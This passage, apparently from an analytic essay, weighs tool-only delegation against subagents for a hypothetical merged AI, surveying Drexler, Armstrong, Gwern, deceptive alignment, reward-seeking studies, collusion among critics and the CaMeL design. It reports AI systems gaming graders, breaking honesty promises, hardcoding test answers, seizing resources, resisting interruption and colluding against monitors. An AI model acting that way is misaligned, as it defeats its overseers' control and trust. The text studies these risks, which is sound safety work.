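 They are also the easiest to live with, because nothing in the system resists correction.

### Plans that turn the planner into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that even a planning tool that only reports, seemingly the safest tool the centre could have, can lead to the creation of an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. A good plan uses those resources efficiently, and they include the tool itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

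Suppose the centre asks a tool for the cheapest way to limit blackouts next year, and each blackout costs 20. Building batteries costs 100 and leaves an expected three blackouts, for a total of 160. Connecting the planning software to every switch in the grid, with permanent permission to operate them, costs 5 and leaves one blackout, for a total of 25. A tool that ranks the plans accurately will put the second one first, even if it has no desire for power.

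A centre that keeps to its rule can refuse such a plan, but it may not recognise every version. Armstrong suggested that a complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, copy its software into an agent's design, or lead the owner to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. A commenter gave a more everyday example of a machine that treats itself as a resource. The machine has one module for each of two types of problem. When its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, it sells the second module on eBay.

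Another commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent to continue the job, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Somebody correctly replied that the tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still describe an agent. Limiting how long the tool runs does not limit what its plan contains, so the centre has to restrict the plan's contents separately. It could forbid plans from using the tool's own software or any new system with the authority to choose its means. This would rule out the plan to connect the software to every switch, but the centre could still gradually come to rely on the tool's advice, because that needs no extra resources.

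That risk depends partly on how the centre scores advice. If it rewards a tool for the results after the centre reads its advice, it also rewards the tool for steering the centre's decisions. As with the electricity forecast, the remedy is to score the tool on what would follow from each option, ignoring the effects of the advice itself. Drexler proposes this too, but concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. This pressure should be weaker inside a merged AI than in a market for human attention, because the centre is both the only audience and the scorer.

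One defender of Armstrong's argument said it certainly holds for a toy case with one tool design and one agent design, and the real question was how far it generalises. The argument depends on a tool that includes itself among the available means and a score that ignores the loss of control, and the centre can influence both.

### Searches that find the wrong answer

Bostrom also worried more broadly about powerful searches. *Superintelligence* describes an experiment that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit worked as a makeshift radio. It used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, then amplified them.

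A stronger search makes such results more likely. Suppose one telescope design in 10,000 exploits an error in the simulator and outscores every design that doesn't. A search through 100 random candidates has about a 1% chance of including such a design. A search through 100,000 has a more than 99.99% chance of including one, and would then select a faulty design as the best. Testing the selected design in a second simulator with different errors or building a small prototype would help.

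Bostrom also thought that a sophisticated search might have to plan its own work, such as what to examine first and how to use its computing power. Its plans might then include acquiring more hardware or preventing interruptions, because these would help the search, and it might begin to act like an agent before producing any answer.

Bostrom listed subgoals, including self-preservation, greater intelligence and more resources, that would serve a wide range of final goals. Drexler replies that they are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation program, whose job ends with the last sentence, would waste effort by securing its own future.

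A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded, though. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a system meant to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Asking for the best possible mirror poses the same problem, so the centre should ask for a mirror within a stated tolerance and limit the computing power for the search.

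### Goals that training leaves behind

A system given a perfectly worded task may still pursue something else, because training rewards what it does, whatever its reasons. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains that training looks for a program that scores well, and that such a program can itself be a search for ways to achieve some objective. That objective has to match the intended one only on the training cases. In what Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during training to protect a different objective that it will pursue later. They thought that varied tasks made learned objectives more likely, and suggested Drexler's services as a possible way to keep training tasks restricted.

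In 2019 this was mostly theory. Researchers have since studied one learned goal in detail, satisfying the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output). Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game reward-hacked by learning to spin in circles for points, but it had no concept of a grader to please. A model that considers faking its test results, and refrains only because a grader might notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

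Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, about a world in which graders reward one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a version with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code the way it believes graders reward, the model is seeking reward. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not produce this result by imitating such descriptions.

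Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to complete the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward completion, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, while their handling of conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

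These results cover coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues do not claim they hold for models in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reward-seeking, but other details of the training seem to matter.

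Varied training may be one of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice runs. If they all take place in one environment, a skill specific to that environment can be practised in every run. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specific skill gets only 10 runs, while working out what the grader rewards can still be practised in all 1,000.

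A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end. The variety needed, plotted against the reasoning's initial frequency on logarithmic scales, roughly follows a straight line. Variety also favours arithmetic and other harmless general skills, so a strategy's usefulness across environments is not by itself a sign of danger.

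### What this means for narrow tools

These findings give a merged AI a reason to train its tools narrowly. A furnace tool that has only scheduled one kind of furnace would gain little from learning a general theory of graders. But a narrowly trained tool can still learn the wrong aim. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing system that learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin it was rewarded for collecting, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. A furnace tool could similarly learn to keep a faulty thermometer at the right reading.

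A tool's origin matters as well as its final training. Adapting one broadly trained model to many jobs often takes fewer resources than training a new model for each, and the adapted tools may inherit reward-seeking from the shared model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how traits spread when they are not part of the reward function. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form gives the change in a trait's average as Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is the trait, w is the factor by which selection multiplies each output, and w̄ is the average of w.

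Suppose 20% of a scheduling tool's answers pad their requests, asking for more computing power than they need. These answers score 0.9 on average, because the extra power helps, and the others score 0.6. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its score, the covariance between the score, w, and padding is 0.048, and the average score is 0.66. The share of padded requests therefore rises by about 7 percentage points (0.048 / 0.66), to 27%, although nobody rewarded padding as such. If no answers pad their requests, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero. In the small simulated system in *Trait Hitchhiking*, traits correlated with reward also became more common, while a trait that no output displayed could not change.

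A centre should therefore check a general model for reward-seeking before adapting it into a thousand tools. Starting from scratch would reduce this risk, but it might give up the broad knowledge that helps tools such as translation programs. Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks can combine such knowledge with firm bounds. The 2026 results suggest a distinction between reading about many subjects and practising many tasks for reward, since the prediction about variety concerns the practice.

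The centre cannot train a tool on every case it will meet, so it also needs to know how training will affect the tool's behaviour in other cases. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models a principal that chooses some situations in which to train an agent and prescribes what to do there. Training shifts the agent's bias, and the agent acts on the new bias in all other situations. In the model, the principal often does best by overcorrecting. Suppose a furnace controller cools glass 10 degrees an hour too fast, and training moves its cooling rate in untrained cases halfway towards the rate it practises. If it practises the correct rate, it will still cool 5 degrees an hour too fast in untrained cases. If it practises cooling 10 degrees an hour too slowly, it will cool at the correct rate in untrained cases, but too slowly in the trained ones.

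This works only if the principal knows roughly how the agent generalises. Gao and Wolitzky find that if any pattern of bias is possible, training has no value beyond the situations it covers. They also find that an agent whose preferences change easily can be worse for its principal, unless the principal knows which biases are possible and full alignment is among them. A centre that designed its own tools might know more about their possible biases than human developers do.

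Some writers doubt that capable systems can remain tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claims that AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. It also notes that AI companies were deliberately trying to build agents. Such cases are good evidence that training can instil unwanted habits, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer wants narrow tools and accepts lower performance to get them.

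Monitoring the tools' internal activity may help. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A centre could run similar monitors on every tool, in addition to training them on short tasks. A reward-seeking tool would still be far from a subagent with plans of its own. It would probably behave well under a good grader, and the greatest risk to the centre would come from work that nobody checked.

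### Whether services add up to an agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that a system of services would behave much more like an agent than Drexler claimed. When a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out, it is more efficient to remove the executive. The services then merge into a single system, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

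For human clients, this would mean losing control to a new agent. A merged AI is already an agent, and its centre has the role that Ngo expects humans to lose. Ngo's second argument is more troubling for a merged AI. Combining many services to perform new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, so somebody will want an overseer service to do it. Training the overseer to carry out and monitor complex plans would probably take very long episodes. If the overseer acquired a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

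The centre can oversee its tools itself without creating a second agent, but if it hands all the coordination to another system, that system is a subagent, even if the centre calls it a tool. Drexler would instead divide coordination into selecting services, supplying resources, checking quality and installing upgrades, each a separate task with a limited scope and duration. Ngo anticipated this answer and thought the disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

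A collection of tools might also come to preserve itself without any overseer. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms and finds them throughout the economy. Software, for example, lasts longer if it is useful and does not disrupt its own operation, though it has no wish to survive. Suppose half of the centre's tools store their records in a format that only they can read. Each year the centre replaces 20% of the ordinary tools but only 5% of these, because they are harder to remove. Even if half of the replacements are ordinary, the share of hard-to-remove tools will climb towards 80%. Drexler is right that this is not evidence of a will, but the centre could still end up with tools that it can't easily replace. A common format for records would be a simple precaution.

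### The Soares–Drexler exchange

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued to Drexler that if developers split a system into services, either the services lack what is central to intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them is so generally intelligent that it poses the whole alignment problem. Ngo had made a milder version of this argument, that more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something competitive.

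Drexler answered that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument about collusion. That argument holds that very intelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that are natural to set up, and it does not assume that intelligence must be limited. This answers the charge that Drexler's plan needs weak parts, but it does not fully answer Soares, because mutual checking works best among systems of comparable ability. If one design tool is far ahead of all its critics, they may be unable to tell a brilliant design from a treacherous one.

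A participant in the same discussion defended a related design and accepted that one of its components would hold most of the intelligence. Formal specifications would direct that component, and automatic checks would compare its designs with them. The participant did not mind being accused of bypassing the central problem, if that problem was to build a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

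Unlike Drexler's human clients, a merged AI can leave work that needs what Soares calls the heart of intelligence to its centre, a general intelligence whose goals its founders inspected. Weaker tools can do the rest. The dilemma then applies only when work is too difficult for a narrow tool and there is too much of it for the centre to do.

### Why collusion might fail

Drexler's argument about collusion starts from the worst case, in which the tools have goals of their own and might deceive their client together. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions and know all this about one another. It is hardest among many different systems that each make a single decision and see little of what the others do, when even one defection would make the collusion fail. The varied proposers and critics that Drexler recommends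 for design work would therefore make collusion difficult as well as improve the answers.

Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of going along with a deceptive proposal. If the critics decide independently, the chance that all of them go along with it is 59% with five critics and 12% with twenty. Adding independent critics is therefore a powerful safeguard even when every one of them is untrustworthy.

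The calculation depends heavily on the critics making errors independently. If there is a 50% chance that all the critics share a flaw that makes them approve the deception, no number of critics can reduce its chance of success below 50%. The tools of a merged AI come from one development process and may descend from one model, so a shared flaw is a serious possibility. A centre that wants independent critics needs ones trained on different data and with different methods. False alarms are another problem. If each of twenty critics wrongly objects to 5% of good proposals, again independently, then 64% of good proposals will meet at least one objection, and somebody has to look into those objections.

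Drexler considers the objection that superintelligent systems might collude without communicating, because each could infer that others like it exist and reason its way to the same conspiracy. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer the existence of critics and competitors unlike themselves, and would conclude that deception was risky. This reply is persuasive where the systems differ, but neither side has shown how different they would need to be.

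### A predictor without goals

Drexler's arrangement is designed to get honest answers from parts that may have goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes avoiding such goals with a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict the world without acting in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with estimated probabilities. The system is meant to track its uncertainty, and not to imitate or please people.

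Suppose the centre asks whether a telescope's motors will fail within fifty years. The system gives an 80% probability to a theory of wear that implies a 10% chance of failure, and a 20% probability to a rival theory that implies a 60% chance. If it used only the likelier theory, it would answer 10%. Weighting both theories by their probabilities gives 20%, which might be enough for the centre to order better motors.

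Bengio and colleagues also propose using such a system as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. A merged AI could use it to screen its tools' plans, with harm defined by the centre's goals. This would suit the centre because a predictor with no preference about which plans go ahead has no incentive to favour the tools.

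The 2025 paper is a research plan, and its main difficulty is training a predictor that has no goals. Hubinger and colleagues' concern also applies here, because a system might predict well in training only because doing so serves a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues hope to reduce this risk with a training objective whose only correct solution is the probabilities that follow from the data and the system's starting assumptions. More computing power should then bring the system's answers closer to those probabilities.

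Even a predictor with no goals would become part of an agent if its answers directly controlled the grid's switches, like the critic and actor that Kenton and colleagues describe.

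## How much capability the restriction costs

Every precaution against divergent goals makes the tools less capable. A furnace tool trained on only one kind of furnace has learned less than it could have, and a planning tool that is only allowed to report must wait for something else to test its plan. If subagents would achieve far more than tools with the same resources, the centre might do better to appoint them and accept some disloyalty.

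### Learning by choosing what to do

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools, which only compute answers for humans to act on, will fall behind agents, which choose their own actions. One reason is economic, since buyers want jobs done more than they want advice. Gwern also argues that tools will be less intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on each question and which experiment to run next, and Gwern expects these choices to improve its answers.

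Suppose the telescope factory knows that a new glass cracks somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and needs to find the temperature to within 1 degree. If the factory has to fix all the tests in advance, it needs about a thousand, one for each degree. An experimenter who picks each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 degrees, go on to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites a similar result for a toy problem in machine learning, where choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Researchers who analyse a medical trial's results as they arrive can likewise often stop the trial after a fraction of the usual number of patients.

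Gwern finds useful choices of this kind at every level of an AI system. Many neural networks focus on some parts of their input and ignore others, and some choose how long to compute. Training programs can pick out the hardest examples, and search programs can design new networks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions absent from those games. For some skills, a fixed collection of data would be nearly useless. A record of random movements by a robot arm would contain almost no successful grips, whereas a robot that can act can repeat its best attempt and refine it.

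Much of this is compatible with tool-only delegation, because a merged AI's tools are allowed to act. The halving procedure is a fixed rule, so the centre could approve it along with a range of temperatures and a limit of ten tests. Concentrating on part of an input requires no goal beyond the task. A tool may also have learned by trial and error, since Drexler counts systems that do reinforcement learning in separate episodes as services. A Go program that stops learning once deployed would qualify, although reinforcement learning brings back the risk of reward-seeking.

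The rule does restrict exploration whose steps nobody can list beforehand. Suppose the glass cracks at a far lower temperature than anyone expected. An agent might send for sand from a different quarry, reline the furnace or borrow a microscope from the medicine laboratories. A tool would report the odd result and stop. The centre could then authorise any of those steps, but only if it or a planning tool had enough information about the glass to come up with them. The rule probably reduces capability mostly in work like this, which is more common in research than in manufacturing.

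### A proof that assumes loyalty

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. Where other actions would not help, it does as well as the tool, and where they would help, it does better. If T is the set of things the tool can do, A is the larger set open to the agent, and V is the value of the result, then

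max V over A ≥ max V over T.

Gwern adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof also assumes that the agent chooses by V, so it wants what its principal wants. Suppose a tool can return either of two mirror designs, worth 6 and 5 to the centre. A subagent could return either design or seize steel from the medicine plants, which is worth only 2 to the centre. A faithful subagent returns the better design. But a subagent whose own goal values the designs at 6 and 5 and the steel at 9 takes the steel. The centre then gets 2 instead of the 6 a tool would have given it, because the subagent had the extra option.

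The inequality therefore holds for the best an agent could do, but the dispute about delegation is over how an agent would actually behave. If a merged AI could make copies of itself that stayed faithful in any job, Gwern's proof would apply to them and the centre would have little reason to use tools. Otherwise, the centre has to weigh the capability that agents add against their drawbacks.

### When tools are the better bargain

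Let K be the capability cost, the value of results that agents could achieve and tools could not. Let C be the cost of specifying bounded tasks and checking the results. Let M, B and R be the agency costs of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Leaving aside any loss from delay, tools are better for the centre when

K + C < M + B + R.

Suppose a project would be worth 100 if everything went as the centre wished. The table compares tools to two sets of subagents, one with goals closer to the centre's than the other's are.

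| | Tools | Subagents | Better-aligned subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the costs below | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Specifying and checking | 3 | – | – |
| Monitoring | – | 8 | 8 |
| Bonding | – | 2 | 2 |
| Residual loss | – | 12 | 5 |
| Left for the centre | 82 | 78 | 85 |

With the ordinary subagents, the left side of the formula is 15 + 3 = 18 and the right side is 22, so the centre should use tools. If the residual loss falls from 12 to 5, the right side falls to 15 and the centre should use subagents instead. The two arrangements are equally good at a residual loss of 8. A merged AI that got better at making loyal subagents would therefore have less reason to follow the rule, while one that got better at describing tasks precisely would have more.

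The residual loss is an expected value, so rare disasters count towards it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a better-aligned subagent turns against the centre and destroys other projects worth 1,000. That adds 10 to the residual loss and leaves the centre with 75, so tools are better again. A centre that judged its subagents only by their ordinary work could easily miss this risk.

The centre also can't adjust one side of the formula without affecting the other. A subagent that may order materials from anywhere can find solutions that a tool would miss, but it can also waste more. Restricting it reduces both its advantage over a tool and the harm it can do. Tools can cause losses too. If the furnace tool saves energy but creates waste for the polishing tool, that waste must be subtracted from the 85.

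### Delegating to an agent with other aims

The formula treats the residual loss as known, but a principal often has to delegate without knowing exactly what an agent believes or wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model the choice of whether to delegate under this uncertainty. They assume that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, which fits a merged AI better than it fits people. Their model starts with differences in beliefs, then adds differences in values, and finally differences in reach, meaning the range of options available to each.

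When only beliefs differ, delegation is a matter of expertise. In one example, a principal has to bet on which of two equally likely states is the true one, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The agent will be 80% sure of one state if it is true and 90% sure of the other if that is true. The principal expects 0 from betting alone. The agent will always bet on the right state, so delegating is worth 1. A principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if it has what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever it learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, it must also expect X to be at least t:

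E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Handing over every decision becomes much harder to justify when values differ too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is justified only if, for every pair of acts, the agent prefers the one the principal would prefer after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. A subagent that wants many telescopes when the centre wants durable ones fails this test, however much it knows about telescopes.

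The requirement is weaker if the principal delegates only some decisions. Suppose a principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. An agent with the same values will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks these estimates are far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the agent's estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. At a price of 0.55, the principal alone would refuse the ticket and get nothing, while the agent would buy it only when rain was coming, for an average gain of 0.225. At a price of 0.90, the agent would wrongly refuse a ticket that was certain to pay, but so would the principal. Delegating these bets never does worse than deciding alone, even though the principal would disagree with some of the agent's choices.

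Delegating can be worthwhile when the delegate has access to more options, even if he knows no more than the person delegating. In another example, Alice and Bob share the same beliefs and values, and each opens any box whose average payoff is at least zero. Both have access to three boxes with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob also has access to two boxes that contain only gains, with averages of 2.5 and 5. Herrmann and colleagues score each of them by subtracting expected gains from expected losses, counting a missed gain as a loss, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice makes about 0.67 per box and Bob makes 1.90. Bob could therefore keep 1 from each box for himself, a simple kind of misalignment, and Alice would still gain by delegating.

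For a merged AI, the extra boxes represent results that only an agent could get. The model gives the centre a strong reason not to grant anyone open-ended authority over everything, which supports the tool-only rule. But in the model a somewhat disloyal subagent can still be worth having for one kind of decision, and the rule forbids such a subagent. Herrmann and colleagues note that wider reach can also do harm, because an agent that can open more boxes may open some terrible ones. A centre that designs its own subagents can presumably use most of the same equipment itself, so their reach would come largely from being on site and having spare attention.

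The centre would still need to estimate how loyal and how useful a subagent was. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning this by having the principal repeatedly choose whether to delegate and observe the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard method for balancing new trials against known successes settled on the best policy. This approach would suit a factory that makes thousands of small parts, but it is less useful for running a power grid, where one failed trial could do more harm than the information was worth.

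### Specialised parts or one trained whole

Drexler doubted that the restriction would reduce capability much. Designers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, rather than building one vehicle that does everything fairly well. Drexler expected AI systems to specialise too, for much the same reason that people do different jobs. When a new task came up, a service that builds other services would train a new system or combine existing ones.

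Rohin Shah disagreed in a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, arguing that deep learning had shown that training a system end to end, on the whole job at once, works better than assembling it from designed parts. End-to-end training had already proved better in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Designed systems usually come first because they need less computing power. Shah therefore expected AI services to arrive before a single general agent, which would then outperform them at most tasks. In the telescope project, the mirror tool and the mount tool can exchange only the information included in their specifications. A system trained on whole telescopes might get better pictures by combining a slightly worse mirror with a more flexible mount.

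Wei Dai raised a different problem in the discussion below the summary. Some useful services, such as predicting how disruptive a new technology will be, are hard to imagine as narrow systems. There is little past data to learn from, and a narrow system would probably miss whatever was new about the situation. A general reasoner might manage it, but could then replace many of the narrow services too. Shah had no detailed answer, but imagined splitting such work into smaller and smaller questions until simple systems could answer them. A merged AI already has a general reasoner at its centre, so it can make such predictions itself if there aren't too many of them.

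Robin Hanson defended specialisation in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that progress usually comes from many small advances, so a single system is unlikely to suddenly leap ahead. Drexler's argument concerns lumpy tasks, which are inefficient to divide among several systems, and Hanson's evidence about those came mostly from business. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not become huge, although Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Firms tend to make things for themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions or when a contract for it would be hard to write, and they buy the rest. Hanson added that beginners usually overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without much internal structure.

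Hanson quotes one critic of Drexler, Peter McCluskey, who accepted that dividing software into modules normally makes it easier to develop but thought this mattered less for machine learning. Another critic, Richard Ngo, argued that many complex tasks do not divide easily, and that services which need similar abilities would be more efficient as one system. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and that larger ones would need more.

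The evidence from firms applies only partly to a merged AI, which might have fewer of the conflicts of interest that limit the size of firms. A firm's suppliers are also agents with their own goals, so the success of markets is little evidence of how well tools would work. But the choice between making and buying does suggest that a merged AI would lose most by using tools for jobs that depend closely on many other jobs, and for jobs whose results are hard to describe in advance.

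A later objection is that foundation models, which are trained broadly and then adapted to many jobs, have displaced the narrow services Drexler pictured. Suppose training a new system from scratch costs 100, while training a general model costs 1,000 and adapting it to each task costs 1. Separate systems are cheaper for five tasks, at 500 compared with 1,005, but the general model is cheaper for a thousand tasks, at 2,000 compared with 100,000.

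In 2023, participants in a long discussion under the post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued about how far this counts against Drexler. One pointed out that Drexler had described a world of many services, but the field had produced three big laboratories, each with one big model. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 shared the same memories and much the same values, so if they tried to take over the world, they would act more like one agent. Another participant replied that GPT-4 was very general but still a bounded service, which did not coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals. Many companies have since turned such models into agents, but a model with broad knowledge can still have a bounded task, as a translation program does.

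When Drexler revisited the model in 2023, he similarly argued that general ability makes it easier to fit a system to a narrow role. He had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many of them. He conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, which weakened his earlier argument that they would be too complex. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a set of task-focused systems.

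Apart from the risk of shared flaws, this favours tool-only delegation, because the centre can get broad knowledge with few resources and without giving anything a goal. But it leaves open whether the same model works better when it is allowed to choose its own next step.

### Fixed pipelines against agents

Software repair is a good test because researchers have given the same bugs to agents and to fixed pipelines, in which the designers decide the order of the steps. Most of these researchers use SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from public software projects. The system has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Subsets of SWE-bench include SWE-bench Lite, with 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 that people have checked.

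*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline in which a language model never decides what to do next. The model picks suspicious files from a list of the project's files, then narrows the search to particular functions and lines. It proposes several repairs and writes tests that reproduce the bug, and the pipeline uses the tests to choose one repair. The pipeline fixed 96 of the 300 Lite problems (32%), more than any open-source agent of the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. Xia and colleagues thought that agents, which could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, often got confused and built on their own mistakes. In Gwern's terms, these agents had not learned when acting was unhelpful.

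Other teams soon improved on this design. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a survey of the submitted systems, lists a variant that found the faulty code differently but kept the later stages, and fixed 41% of the Lite problems.

In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the search for information. They put as much of a project's code as would fit into the input of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for a repair. The model fixed 38% of the Verified problems, compared with 32% when it worked inside carefully tuned agent software. The strongest agents of the time, which used other models, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50.8% by the same method. Jiang and colleagues explain that freedom to explore helps an agent little here, because everything it could discover is already in the files. Exploration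 would matter much more to a robot in an unfamiliar building, which would have to discover its surroundings.

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison, because it used one model both in a pipeline and as an agent. The pipeline fixed 60.4% of the Verified problems when it wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests for each and picked the repair that did best, but 48.0% with one repair and one test. After further training on 5,000 recorded examples of agents at work, the model fixed 48.6% as an agent with a single attempt. That is three more problems out of 500 than the pipeline fixed with one repair and one test, so the pipeline's large advantage came from making many attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the pipeline, since most of the model's training was for that kind of work. Yang and colleagues also found that skills learned in the pipeline made the agent easier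 to train, so a developer who builds good tools may already have done most of the work needed to build a good agent.

Smaller models can depend much more on being able to act. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on 100 Verified problems. As an agent it fixed 31. When it had to answer once, from a long input that included every file it needed, it fixed none. Another small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, fixed 7% under the same conditions. Many of the answers failed because they had the wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist, errors that would show up as soon as an agent tried to apply the change. Jiang and colleagues had avoided some of these errors by using a simpler format for changes and by testing eight candidates for each problem. The agent's successes in Raju and colleagues' study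 came from fairly short sequences of small steps, and a centre can divide up work for its tools in much the same way.

An agent sometimes does better when a separate stage handles part of its work. *CodeScout* (2026) adds a stage that expands the problem report before the agent starts. This raised the number of Verified problems that an agent running GPT-5-mini fixed from 194 to 209. When the researchers instead asked the agent to do the same preparation itself as it worked, it fixed only 177. Two other models showed the same pattern. Letting the agent choose how to do that step made the results worse, although an agent still did the rest of the job.

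### Taking away the power to act

Pipelines change how a whole job proceeds. CaMeL, a security design from 2025, gives a more direct measure of how much capability a system loses when part of it is denied the power to act. It is meant to protect AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the documents they read. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model sees the user's request and writes a program that fixes which actions the system may take and in what order. Another model reads the documents but cannot take any actions. Its findings can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. This is close to tool-only delegation, with the program as the procedure that the centre has approved.

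Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of capability on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent hands out work to four specialised ones. They tried five language models on 112 tasks, after removing 29 that nobody could complete as written. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A stricter version, which also controls what agents may tell one another, lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. On another set of tasks, the strongest models again lost less than two of the weaker ones, though the loss did not shrink steadily with ability.

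Some of the loss comes from having to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can look at what a database returns and then decide how to read it, but the planning model in CaMeL has to write that part of the program beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every result's format before the design worked reasonably well. This would be less of a problem for the centre of a merged AI, which is allowed to read whatever its tools return and write a new plan, whereas CaMeL never shows its planner the documents because they might mislead it.

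### How far the figures apply to a merged AI

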